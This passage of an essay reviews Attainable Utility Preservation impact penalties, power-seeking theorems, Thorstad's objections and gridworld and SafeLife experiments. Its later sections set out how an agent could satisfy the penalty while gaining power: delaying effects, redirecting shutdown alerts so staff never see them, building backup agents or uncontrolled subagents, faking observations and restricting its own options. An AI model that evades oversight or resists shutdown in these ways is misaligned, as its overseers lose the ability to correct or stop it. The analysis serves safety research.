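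AUP measures something very similar. It also averages over goals, but it takes the size of each change before averaging, and the average size of several changes is never smaller than the size of their average. So if power means average attainable utility on the auxiliary goals, an action that raises power by 0.3 must incur a penalty of at least 0.3 before weighting. This result is much more useful than Theorem 1 because it sets a minimum penalty. The minimum holds only if the agent's estimates are correct, so it is more likely to hold for capable agents.

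The 2021 theorems show that states with more options give more power under most reward functions. "Most" is defined by comparing all the versions of any reward function that can be made by swapping rewards between states. If the options from one state include a copy of the options from another, at least as many versions favour the state with more options as favour the other. An agent that is permanently shut down has only one option, so most reward functions favour almost anything else.

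These results assume an agent that acts optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops that assumption. Its example is a simplified game of Pac-Man in which the player either dies to a ghost or escapes and reaches a cherry or an apple. A goal can assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple in six ways. Death is best in two of them, and escaping is best in four.

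Their example can also show what an AUP penalty would detect. Suppose that the ghost will catch Pac-Man if he does nothing, and that the six goals are the auxiliary goals, with their values divided by 10.

| Value of death, cherry, apple | Attainable if he waits | Attainable if he escapes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1, 0, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
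| 0.5, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 0, 1, 0.5 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

Escaping raises the average by 1/3, but the penalty is 2/3 because the two goals that favour death also add to it. The escape shows up under all six goals, so designers who picked just one at random would still detect it. Unlike Turner's off-switch example, this one doesn't assume that death is worth nothing.

Turner and Tadepalli's general condition is that a decision procedure is retargetable, meaning that changing its settings, such as by swapping the rewards for two outcomes, can redirect it from one outcome to another. If every setting that leads to death has n distinct variants that lead to survival, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. The agent doesn't have to be optimal or even sensible, since a procedure that picks an outcome at random satisfies the condition. A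 procedure that always picks the same outcome, whatever its settings, may not.

Turner and Tadepalli then apply the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords and other items. They consider rewards that depend on which items the player holds at the end. DQN, a 2015 learning algorithm, can't explore well enough to leave the first room, so no choice of these rewards can make it get a sword. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will stay in the first room for the key if keys are worth more, and leave to get the sword if swords are worth more. Go-Explore, from 2021, can probably find far more of the level and is even more retargetable. They speculate that impressive algorithms in general will be retargetable.

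This fits Turner's 2018 prediction quite well. An agent that can't find its way out of the first room would estimate its chance of getting a sword at zero wherever it stood, so opening the door wouldn't change that estimate. Once it can explore, opening the door changes its estimates for several goals at once. The penalty therefore becomes more accurate as the agent improves, but power also becomes more useful to the agent, so the penalty has to outweigh a stronger incentive to seek it.

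The theorems don't establish what a trained agent will do. Turner and Tadepalli's analysis of the game is only partly formal, and they didn't see how to apply their main result to environments with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe. They also warn that a trained agent may not be pursuing its reward. Turner later added a similar warning to his 2018 post, saying it is a misconception that reward functions specify an agent's goals. In his original argument, he assumed that the agent maximizes task reward minus the penalty. A trained agent could understand exactly how an action would change its abilities and still take it because training had given it a different aim.

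### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that the power-seeking theorems offer little support for the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. He points out that agents won't necessarily pursue power just because it would help with many goals. More money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

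AUP needs only the weaker claim. The penalty works if power would help with the auxiliary goals, whether or not any agent would seek it. His objection that the theorems describe agents with little moral understanding therefore doesn't count against AUP either. He compares such agents to someone who could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the moral values of those four acts would favour something other than helping, but that is no reason to expect a decent person to harm her. This is a good objection to a prediction about what agents will want, but an auxiliary goal doesn't have to be one that any sensible agent would hold.

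Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, who won't choose reward functions at random. The lack of assumptions is an advantage for AUP, because designers can choose the auxiliary goals at random and then use a theorem about most goals to infer what their sample probably contains.

One of Thorstad's objections does weaken the case for AUP. The theorems are mostly about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and the 2021 paper only conjectured that agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might not preserve an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. AUP would penalize a loss of options as well as a gain, but if a takeover opened some options and closed others, its effect on the agent's ability to achieve a random set of goals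 would be hard to predict. The theorems therefore support AUP's treatment of the off-switch much better than its treatment of money or political influence.

Thorstad's sharpest example, which he calls Dreamland, replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If the network is big enough, it contains a copy of all the options outside, so the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going in. Either a sophisticated agent would see that one sheep count is much like another, in which case counting the states an agent can reach reveals little about its preferences, or designers could make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland.

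For AUP, the example shows that the number of options can be a poor measure of power. Suppose each auxiliary goal gives every outcome a random value between 0 and 1. The best of k outcomes is then worth k/(k + 1) on average. If an agent has 3 outcomes open to it and a single chance to enter a Dreamland with 99, entering raises its average attainable utility from 0.75 to 0.99. AUP would penalize the agent heavily for entering, even though it would be retiring to a dream rather than gaining power.

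That mistake is harmless, but the same arithmetic causes a more serious one. The more options an agent already has, the less its average over random goals like these rises when it doubles them. Going from 2 possible outcomes to 4, while keeping the original 2, raises the average by 0.13, but going from 1,000 to 2,000 raises it by only about 0.0005. Turner's impact unit might correct for some of this, since the effect of making one paperclip would probably shrink too. Goals that keep rewarding extra resources would work better, but designers would have to choose them for that purpose, and the currency argument was supposed to make such choices unnecessary.

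## What have experiments with simple agents shown?

Turner's 2018 post also reported small experiments in seven gridworlds, which are board-like levels where an agent moves one square at a time. Each level tested for one kind of side effect or bad incentive. He built two versions of AUP, and the weaker one had problems on two levels. This supports half of his prediction, that the penalty is harder to make work in less capable agents.

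### Planning and learning by table

One version was a planner with access to the simulator that ran the level, so it could try out sequences of moves before making any. The other kept a table with an estimated value for each move in each state, and corrected these estimates by playing the level many times. It first learned values for the auxiliary goals, each of which rewarded one arrangement of the board. It then used changes in those values as the penalty while it learned the task.

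The planner can simulate making a move and then standing still for the rest of its plan, and compare that with standing still from the start. The table learner can only compare acting now with waiting a single step, because each entry in its table gives the value of one move followed by the best possible play.

The difference matters on a level where the agent has to cross a dog's path without running the dog over. Stepping into the path is harmless if the agent keeps walking, but not if it stops there. The planner's comparison includes stopping there, so the planner delays crossing until near the end of its plan, when it is no longer penalized for waiting in the dog's path. The table learner can't compare several steps of waiting. The planner's delay is only partly reassuring, because Turner had worried that agents would postpone risky actions until the penalty no longer covered the consequences.

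The table learner had the same trouble on a level where the agent shuts down after two turns unless it disables its off-switch. The learner's one-step comparison leaves out most of what the agent gains by disabling the switch, as in the earlier calculation where the penalty came to 1 instead of 250.

These results are direct evidence about weaker implementations because the levels and the idea of impact stayed the same. The main difference was in the world model, since only the planner could simulate what would happen in the level. But the levels were very simple. Someone told Turner that using them was like demonstrating the intelligence of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, by showing that it could learn noughts and crosses. Turner still thought the results supported his basic premises.

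### Five levels and seven agents

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, ran a more careful comparison on five levels. The side effects were pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. Each episode lasted at most 20 steps. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task. If it caused the side effect, the experimenters subtracted 2 points from a score hidden from the agent.

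The experiments used 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1, so the goals contained no information about crates or people. The table learner played 6,000 episodes, moving at random for the first 4,000. The planners looked 9 steps ahead with a perfect model of the level. All of the planners except the relative reachability agent used the auxiliary values that the table learner had learned.

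| Agent | Perfect model? | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, table learner | no | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, planner | yes | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | yes | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
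| AUP, losses only | yes | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | yes | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The table learner failed only on the off-switch. This fits Turner's prediction, but not his reason for it, which was that weak agents wouldn't see how their abilities are connected. The planner passed with the same auxiliary values, so the learner's estimates were good enough. The learner failed because it couldn't simulate several steps of waiting, and more practice at the same one-step comparison wouldn't have helped.

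A heavier penalty didn't help much either. In the earlier example with one auxiliary goal, the learner's penalty for disabling the switch is 1 and the value of waiting is 249. The 2019 version of AUP divides the first by the second, which gives about 0.004, far too small to deter an agent that can earn 1 by finishing its task. In the experiment, the learner left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. At that weight, the agent never finishes a level by reaching the goal. Reaching it ends the episode, so every auxiliary value falls to zero, the scaled penalty is 1, and the agent receives 1 − λ, which is negative. A weight high enough to stop the weak agent from disabling its off-switch therefore made it useless for most of the other tasks.

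Even with a perfect model, four of the five planners failed at least one level, because their penalties used the wrong baseline or didn't cover gains. The agents that failed the vase level were offsetting, which the inaction baseline encourages. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five levels if it used AUP's baseline and penalized gains. If so, AUP did better here because of those two design choices, not because it used random goals.

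*Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*, the post in which Turner presented an early version of this paper, also compares planning and learning. With a generous impact budget (a light penalty), the learning agent interfered with the sushi on the conveyor belt. Turner blamed the learning process, because planners with the same learned auxiliary values and the same budget consistently behaved well. He also thought 14 successes out of 20 on the crate level was too low. After further work, he reported that his suspicions were right and updated the paper. The early results therefore depended partly on how well the agent had learned, even on a very small board.

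### How far ahead the agent looked

The 2019 paper's test of the discount factor, γ, comes closest to an experiment on planning horizon. At γ = 0.5, a reward 20 steps away counts for about a millionth as much as an immediate one. At γ = 0.9 it counts for 12% as much, and at γ = 0.996 it counts for 92% as much.

Turner and colleagues varied γ for the table learner and found that AUP worked best on the crate level when γ was about 0.996. Low γ led to the large movement penalties mentioned earlier. As γ rose from 0.996 towards 1, performance fell because the auxiliary values took longer to learn.

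A small calculation shows why a short horizon makes the penalty for moving large. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives 0.8 for each step the agent spends in the square to its right and 0.4 for each step anywhere else. Moving there now instead of one step later adds 0.4 to the total, whatever γ is. With γ at 0.5, the agent could earn a total of 1.2 if it waited one step, so the scaled penalty is 0.4/1.2, or 0.33. With γ at 0.996, it could earn 199.6, and the scaled penalty is 0.002. At the paper's usual λ of 0.67, the larger penalty, applied to five moves, would exceed the reward for the task.

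So the short-sighted agent was too cautious. This supports Turner's view that AUP is harder to get working in weak agents, but it isn't an example of a weak agent causing more damage. In the corridor example, a short horizon had the opposite effect, because an agent that looked only 2 steps ahead saw no difference between having the key and not having it. The random goals in the experiment put a value on every square, so movement affected them immediately, which wouldn't have happened with goals about distant rooms.

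The drop in performance when γ is near 1 doesn't show that looking further ahead is bad for the penalty. The agent had the same 6,000 episodes at every setting, and one that learned faster might have kept improving as γ rose. The test also didn't isolate the penalty's horizon, because the learning rule used the same γ for the auxiliary goals and the agent's own task. Episodes lasted at most 20 steps, so the test can't show what happens when an action has consequences hundreds of steps later.

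Turner and colleagues also varied the penalty weight, λ, and the number of auxiliary goals. On the crate level, side effects returned when λ was small. They suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which should reduce the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. Five random auxiliary goals were enough. They took this as a sign that the agent's abilities to achieve different goals rise and fall together, since otherwise they would have needed an enormous number of random goals to find a useful one. This gives some support to the idea that power works like a currency, though pushing a crate into a corner of a tiny room rules out a large share of everything that could happen there, so even a few random goals were quite likely to include one that it affected.

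### SafeLife

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) points out that most earlier work on side effects used simple gridworlds, where an agent could often store everything it needed to learn in a table. SafeLife, a test suite by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, is much harder. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. A level has billions of possible states, and disturbing one pattern can set off changes that spread for a long time. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley judged that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments like this one.

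In their 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. Three rewarded the agent for building grey patterns in marked areas, and one for removing red cells. None of the rewards depended on the green patterns already on the board. The side-effect score measured how much the green cells at the end of an episode differed from how they would have been without the agent. A perfect score was 0, and disturbing one green pattern typically added about 4.

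The agent first spent 100,000 steps moving at random while a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward, because a random reward for each state, as in the gridworlds, would have taken far too long to learn. Nobody chose it to represent green cells or anything else in particular. The agent then learned how much of this reward it could obtain and trained on its task with the AUP penalty. The table compares its results with those of an agent trained without a penalty by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

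| Task | Side effects, compared with PPO | Reward, compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns | 28% | somewhat higher |
| Build, with more green cells nearby | 63% | lower |
| Build, while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

AUP reduced side effects on all four tasks and earned more reward on two of them. Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance somewhat. Turner and colleagues replied that this might be true for an agent that already plays optimally, but not for one that is still learning. They suspected that the penalty had also helped the agent learn its task. If so, some of AUP's success here depended on the agent being imperfect, and a better agent would gain less from the penalty.

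The 28% figure may make AUP look better than it is. In separate runs on the same task with the default settings, AUP earned 98% of PPO's reward but caused just over half as many side effects. Results seemed to depend on which random levels the agent had trained on. In the main comparison, the experimenters tested each agent on its training levels, so the table is weak evidence of how AUP would do on new ones. When they trained agents on more levels, side effects tended to rise, though even the worst AUP setting did better than PPO.

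A cruder penalty, applied for every cell that differed from the start of the episode, led the agent to disturb fewer green cells than AUP did on the red-cell task and the task with extra green cells. This penalty closely matched the side-effect score when the board was otherwise still. But the agent always earned less reward than it did with AUP, and it usually earned none when yellow cells appeared at random.

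AUP's worst failure was inaction. The agent became more cautious at a final λ of 0.5, five times the default, and stopped moving at higher values. More surprisingly, AUP performed poorly with four or eight auxiliary goals, although extra goals had helped in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues couldn't explain the poor results.

Another result suggests that the quality of the agent's estimates matters. When the experimenters compressed the agent's view into as many as 64 numbers instead of one, and built the auxiliary goal from those, side effects usually increased. These goals were harder to learn, so the agent's estimates for them were presumably worse. This fits Turner's prediction better than the off-switch result does, since here the agent seems to have misjudged what it could achieve. But a version with 16 numbers did well when every episode took place on a new level.

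The agents in these experiments didn't look very far ahead. They used a γ of 0.97, so a reward 100 steps away counted for only about 5% as much as an immediate one. On the task with extra green cells, an average episode lasted 472 steps for PPO and about 780 for AUP. Evidently a penalty can prevent a good deal of damage even if the agent doesn't look ahead to the end of the task, at least when the damage starts right next to the agent. Turner and colleagues warned that more distant effects might not show up in the agent's auxiliary values at all. That would be a problem for an agent that can affect things well beyond what it can see.

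After these experiments, Turner was fairly optimistic that AUP would solve much of the side-effect problem for AI below human level, which in 2018 he had expected to be the harder range. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and says he has no method that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

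### Reachability and future tasks

The two penalties that Krakovna and colleagues developed also depend on the agent's competence, because both are based on what the agent could do if it acted as well as possible.

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability with a tabular learner on small levels, including the box, vase and sushi examples. They combined different baselines with different measures of deviation. On the box level, measuring only how hard it was to return to the baseline failed with every baseline. After pushing the box sideways, the agent can push it back but ends up on the other side of it, so the move is technically irreversible. The agent therefore received the maximum penalty for pushing the box sideways as well as for pushing it into a corner. Relative reachability and AUP both avoided this problem, and agents using either one with the stepwise inaction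 baseline also left the sushi alone and didn't put the vase back.

These tests varied the penalty but not the agent's ability. However, relative reachability needs a capable agent, because an agent that doesn't know any way to reach a state won't notice when it makes that state unreachable. The method also needs much more computation in large environments, because it compares every pair of states. A level with 50 states has 2,500 pairs, and one with a million states has a trillion.

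Krakovna and colleagues also found a limit in how AUP handled delayed effects. Turner's planners compared acting with waiting at one chosen future step, so they missed anything that happened later. Krakovna and colleagues instead took a weighted average over all future steps:

rollout value of s = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · V(state after k steps of doing nothing from s)

Here V is how well the agent could do at a given goal from that state, and the sum starts at k = 0. The penalty compares this value after acting with the value after waiting. It covers effects at any delay, although later ones count for less. It requires the agent to predict what will happen if it does nothing, which the table learner in Turner's experiments couldn't do.

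The second method rewards the agent for staying able to do whatever people might ask for next. If a robot breaks a vase while carrying a box, it can't later put flowers in that vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, represent each future task as reaching one particular state, and treat all states as equally likely goals. To avoid rewarding the agent for interfering with other people, they compare it with an imaginary reference agent that did nothing during the current task. In a predictable world, the value of a future task is

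V = γ^max(N, N′)

where N is the number of steps our agent would need to reach the goal and N′ is the number the reference agent would need. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the reference agent needs 6 steps. If our agent needs 9, the task is worth 0.39 instead of 0.53, so the agent loses some reward. If it needs only 4, the task is still worth 0.53, and the agent gains nothing from being faster.

In gridworld tests, this method avoided both side effects and interference. Without the reference agent, it led to interference. A simpler reward for keeping actions reversible failed when the task required an irreversible step. Krakovna and colleagues also proved that the method creates no incentive to interfere when the world is fully predictable.

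One neural network estimates the agent's chances at all the future tasks, so the method works only as well as that network has learned. If the robot has never learned to arrange flowers, it gives that task a value of about zero whether or not the vase is intact, so it loses almost no reward by breaking the vase. A more capable robot would give the task a lower value once the vase was broken. But greater capability wouldn't help with the off-switch. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, the reference agent can't complete any future task, so the method values every task at zero whatever our agent does and gives it no reason to leave the switch alone.

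### One penalty at many levels of ability

None of these experiments held a penalty fixed while raising the agent's ability across a wide range. The 2019 comparison came closest, but it tested only two levels of ability, an agent with no world model and an agent with a perfect one. A real agent would be between them, with a model that is right about some things and wrong about others.

The SafeLife agents improved during training, but the experimenters also raised the penalty's weight, λ, from 0.001 to 0.1. They did this so that the agent could learn its task first and become careful later. A fall in side effects over that period could come from a more skilful agent, a heavier penalty or both. The network that estimated the auxiliary values had stopped learning by then, so we also can't tell from these runs whether better estimates make the penalty more reliable.

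There seems to have been little follow-up. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) returns to AUP, but still defines the penalty by how well an agent could do at each auxiliary goal if it acted optimally. A proper test would keep the task, λ and auxiliary goals fixed, and separately vary the accuracy of the world model, the horizon and the amount of training.

It would also need levels that gave a better planner something to exploit. The 2019 planners had about two million sequences to choose from, with five possible moves at each of 9 steps, but no sequence could involve hiring help, copying the agent or acquiring money. Passing all five levels is good evidence that AUP can work when an agent understands a small world perfectly, but very weak evidence about what a capable agent would do in a large one.

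## How could a more capable agent satisfy the penalty and still gain power?

Turner was already worried in 2018 about what a capable planner could exploit in a larger world. He opened *Towards a new impact measure* with a requirement from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field of AI alignment. Yudkowsky wrote that an impact measure for an advanced agent must cover so many kinds of change that there is "no clever strategy" for causing one the measure misses.

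This requirement applies to every plan an agent could consider, so it becomes harder to meet as the agent gets better at searching. Suppose one plan in a million combines a high task reward with a misleadingly low penalty. An agent that compares 1,000 random plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan, while one that compares ten million will almost certainly find one and choose it, because nothing else scores as high.

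Blocking a harmful plan may not help much either. *Low impact*, an entry on the alignment wiki Arbital, warns that the agent may next choose a very similar plan that happens to fall outside the definition of impact. One participant in a discussion of the entry worried most about the change from a weak agent with dumb plans to a smarter one whose plans are partly optimized to look low-impact. Tests on the weak agent can't show how the smarter one will behave.

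In the failures below, the agent calculates the penalty correctly and maximizes task reward minus that penalty, as its designers intended. It has no separate goal of defeating the penalty, but the formula assigns a low penalty to a plan that gains power.

### Delaying the effect

The simplest way to avoid the penalty is to delay an effect until after the period the penalty covers. Suppose an agent runs a warehouse and plans 90 days ahead, but its auxiliary goals cover only the next 30 days. It orders a fleet of machines for delivery in 31 days, with payment on arrival. The agent can't use the machines toward any auxiliary goal within 30 days, so the penalty for ordering them is zero.

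Measuring again the next day doesn't help. The delivery is now within 30 days, but a stepwise baseline compares acting today with waiting today. The machines will arrive either way, so the agent is never penalized for getting the fleet.

Turner's 2018 design closes this gap by requiring the auxiliary goals to cover at least the agent's whole period of operation. Machines delayed until after that period would arrive too late for the agent to use. But the agent can still lower its penalty by postponing a harmful by-product. If a plan produces toxic waste, for example, the agent can seal the waste in drums that will rust through after the measured period. Turner called this tactic "impact shunting".

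### Arranging for later penalties to shrink

An AUP agent gains nothing by undoing an action afterwards, but Turner recognized that it might act earlier to make a later penalty smaller.

Suppose an agent wants to rewrite a company's ordering system, which is worth 0.8 to its task. It expects the rewrite to trigger an automatic alert that makes staff 50 percentage points more likely to switch the agent off. With an impact unit of 0.5, the scaled penalty is 1, so the rewrite is worth −0.2 after the penalty. But the agent could first redirect the alerts to a folder nobody reads. If redirecting them has a scaled penalty of 0.1 and removes the penalty for the rewrite, the whole plan is worth 0.7.

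The penalty for redirecting the alerts may well be small, because there is nothing to report yet. The penalty would be larger if going unnoticed made the auxiliary goals easier to achieve, because redirecting the alerts would then also raise the agent's attainable utility on those goals.

A backup agent gives the same result more directly. *Low impact* describes two agents, each of which will take over the whole task if the other stops. Each reasons that if it did nothing, the outcome would be almost the same, because the other would do the work. Both therefore calculate a low impact, although together they may have an enormous one. Armstrong, whose later argument about subagents appears below, first noticed this problem.

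A single agent could avoid the penalty by arranging to gain the same power whether it acts or waits. Suppose taking over a second warehouse would raise its attainable utility from 0.4 to 0.9. If it has already built a backup that takes over the warehouse for it whenever it waits, its attainable utility is 0.9 either way, so the penalty is zero.

The designers could make the agent count the backup's later effects when it builds the backup. But *Low impact* points out that an agent that minimizes its impact across several tasks has new reasons to interfere. While painting cars, it might set up a system to control the weather so that its later work disturbs the weather less. It might also influence its programmers to give it tasks with less impact.

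### Changing what the agent would observe

The 2018 version of AUP defines goals by what the agent does and observes. An agent could therefore build a device that detects which goal it is pursuing and shows it observations that keep its score the same. Daniel Demski suggested this scheme to Turner, who called it observational wireheading.

Suppose an auxiliary goal is to see a green light on a monitor, and the agent can currently keep the light green half the time. Taking over a factory would let it keep the light green 90% of the time. The agent takes over the factory but also builds a device that would dim the monitor if the agent ever pursued this goal, so that it would still see green only half the time. The agent gains the factory with zero penalty because its attainable utility for the auxiliary goal stays at 0.5.

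Armstrong worked out a more formal version in 2018. On its first move, an agent can either create a powerful helper or do something harmless, and it will observe the same things afterwards either way. For every auxiliary goal that scores these two options differently, there is another goal that swaps their scores and takes about as long to write down. The full version of AUP weights goals by simplicity, so the two options receive about the same penalty.

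Designers could define the auxiliary goals by the state of the world, so that the factory itself counts. Armstrong agreed that this would help, but designers would then have to choose which facts about the world to measure. He had already proposed such a method, called twenty billion questions, which penalizes changes to a very long list of facts, and AUP was supposed to make such a list unnecessary.

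### Intent verification

Turner proposed intent verification as a remedy for all three failures. It rejects actions that don't help with the task, even if their measured impact is low. The agent compares how well it could do at the task after taking an action with how well it could do after waiting. If the action doesn't give a strictly better result, the agent receives a penalty of 1.01. No task is worth more than 1, so the agent never chooses a plan that includes such an action.

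The test should rule out building the false monitor, because the device helps only with the penalty and takes time the agent could spend on the task. Turner expected that if actions were small enough, every plan for avoiding the penalty would include at least one step like this.

The test also rejects some harmless actions. Armstrong imagined a machine that asks an agent how many paperclips to make, then checks that the agent doesn't want more. An agent that requests one paperclip and confirms its answer is showing restraint, but confirming fails the test because the agent could make more by waiting and then changing its answer.

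A commenter pointed out that the test can make an agent delay tasks that can wait. Suppose a task takes 5 steps and the agent has 100 steps in a fully predictable world. Starting on step 1 is no better than starting on step 2, because the agent can finish either way. Starting therefore fails the test until step 96, when any further delay would leave too little time to finish. Turner agreed that this would happen in such worlds but didn't expect them to be common. The delay is still awkward because it pushes the task toward the end of the period, when, as he had acknowledged, the penalty captures less long-term impact.

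Large actions cause a different problem. An agent that writes and runs programs might use one command to both perform the task and redirect the alerts. The command as a whole advances the task, so it would pass the test.

For actions like these, Turner suggested a stricter rule that allows the agent only the best action for its task, or nothing. This rule would exclude the combined command because redirecting the alerts takes effort that could go into the task. But the only actions left are ones that an agent with no penalty would choose, so the ordinary penalty still has to stop the dangerous ones. Turner thought that testing such large actions made little sense, and that it was better to be too strict than too lax.

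One commenter on the 2018 post objected that critics kept describing strange plans and Turner kept replying that another part of the design prevented them. The commenter wanted an argument that covered all possible cases and, without one, wouldn't be surprised if somebody found another failure. The objection is fair, since Yudkowsky's requirement also covers plans nobody has described.

### A second agent

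Turner had expected AUP to penalize an agent for creating a powerful successor about as much as for becoming powerful itself. Stuart Armstrong, who had designed impact measures himself, argued that it wouldn't, most fully in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020).

In his gridworld, a robot earns a task reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button. Robots can go through a one-way door just west of the button to reach it, but they can't go back. The only auxiliary goal gives 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button. The first robot is 8 moves from the red button, so its attainable utility for that goal is γ⁸, or 0.43 if γ is 0.9. The parts for a second robot, the subagent, are next to the first.

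With the stepwise inaction baseline, the robot can set the subagent free without incurring any penalty:

1. It assembles the subagent without legs. It could still walk to the red button just as quickly, so its attainable utility doesn't change.
2. It programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then follow any policy the robot likes.
3. It attaches the legs and switches the subagent on. If the robot set off for the red button now, it would have a two-turn head start, so its attainable utility is still 0.43.
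4. It does nothing from then on. An agent that does nothing has no penalty, whatever the subagent does.

An earlier post in the series, *Appendix*, shows how much power the subagent could gain. In its example world, some squares permanently let a robot teleport, which is the only way to reach the red button. With a heavy penalty, the first robot stays two moves away from these squares as it zigzags towards the blue button. The subagent goes straight to one of the squares and teleports to the blue button. The designers chose the auxiliary goal to keep a robot from gaining this ability, but it works only on the first robot.

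The subagent can also keep the first robot's attainable utility steady. It can promise to take the robot to the red button after a fixed delay if the robot asks, and then dismantle the robot. The robot never asks, but the promise preserves its attainable utility. Small differences add only a small penalty. If the robot's attainable utility is 0.43 after waiting and 0.42 after acting, the penalty is 0.01 before weighting.

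Krakovna and colleagues made this harder by adding inaction rollouts, which compare the results of waiting for many steps. The first robot really is doing nothing, so the subagent can't behave one way in the calculation and another way in reality. Armstrong concludes that these rollouts in effect restore the plain inaction baseline from the moment the robot creates the subagent, so the subagent is under some restrictions.

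But even under the plain baseline, the robot can do much better by building a subagent. Suppose the designers penalize only gains in ability. To avoid a penalty, the robot must stay at least 8 moves from the red button, so it needs 28 moves to reach the blue one. The subagent can take the direct route, right past the red button, in 9 moves. With γ at 0.9, the long route is worth 0.05. If building the subagent takes 10 turns, using it is worth 0.14.

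The subagent avoids the penalty because the formula measures only what the first robot could achieve. When the subagent is one move from the red button, its own attainable utility is 0.9, but the first robot's is still 0.43. This works only if the first robot gives up control of the subagent. If it could shout "go south" and have the subagent step on the button, the first robot's attainable utility would also be 0.9.

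The subagent can't step on the red button either, because if it were about to, the first robot could achieve the auxiliary goal just by waiting, so its attainable utility would rise. The penalty was supposed to stop robots from gaining the ability to press the button, but it now only stops the subagent from pressing it.

Penalties for losing abilities work better. If the first robot has to give its legs to the subagent, it can no longer reach the red button and incurs a penalty. It can avoid the penalty by building a subagent that obeys it, but then it keeps its own abilities, as the penalty requires. Armstrong summarizes the results for different penalties as follows.

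| What the penalty measures | Stepwise inaction baseline | Plain inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gains in the agent's own abilities | Neutralized | Mostly neutralized |
| Losses in the agent's own abilities | Neutralized | Still works |
| Changes that don't depend on the agent's own abilities | Neutralized | Still works |

He therefore thinks subagents weaken AUP more than they weaken relative reachability, which was meant to preserve options and not to limit power. AUP's penalty on gains was its main advantage in the off-switch tests, and it is the part that a subagent most easily defeats.

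A real agent would have to satisfy many more constraints, especially with a large set of auxiliary goals. Armstrong replies that the agent would also have many more actions available, and an intelligent subagent to help it. The penalty also doesn't have to be zero, only lower than the penalty for doing the work directly. This makes his argument plausible for very capable agents, but the gridworld examples don't show how often a suitable subagent would be possible.

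### What the agent could have done

Armstrong's diagnosis also applies to a single robot. AUP measures what an agent could do in the future, so the agent can lower its penalty by restricting its own future actions. In the same gridworld, a robot that could make itself unable to turn while walking could go straight past the red button. Its measured ability to reach the button wouldn't rise, because the robot couldn't turn towards it.

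A few months later, he showed that this makes the penalty time-inconsistent, meaning that an agent would accept a loss now to limit its own later choices. Suppose a robot is 8 moves from a blue button and 7 from a red one. The direct route passes within 3 moves of the red button and ends 7 moves from it. Let γ be 0.9 and λ be 1.

Reaching the blue button is worth γ⁸, or 0.43. The penalties on the way add up to 2(γ³ − γ⁷), or 0.50, so the trip has a net value of −0.07 and the robot stays where it is.

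Now suppose the robot can disable its ability to move south for 14 turns, without using a turn to do so. It needs to move south to reach the red button, so it can't get there before turn 15. Disabling the move has a penalty of γ⁷ − γ¹⁵, or 0.27. The robot can then walk to the blue button with no further penalty, because the delay is the same whether it moves or waits. The trip is now worth 0.43 − 0.27 = 0.16, so the robot disables the move and makes the trip.

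The robot had no reason to go to the red button. It gave up a move it wasn't going to use because having that move available made the penalty for the trip too high.

Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, traces the problem to how the agent calculates attainable utility, not to the stepwise baseline changing at every step. The agent searches over its own possible policies for the best one, so the penalty depends on which actions are available, and removing an action can improve the agent's total score. If the penalty depended only on the current and previous states, it would be an ordinary reward function, and the agent would have no reason to restrict itself.

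Armstrong adds that this is only "kinda" a solution. Designers could describe the disabled move as a new state of the world in which pressing "south" does something else. The set of actions would then formally stay the same and the agent would be time-consistent, but it could still put itself in a state where it can't go south.

### Can designers repair it?

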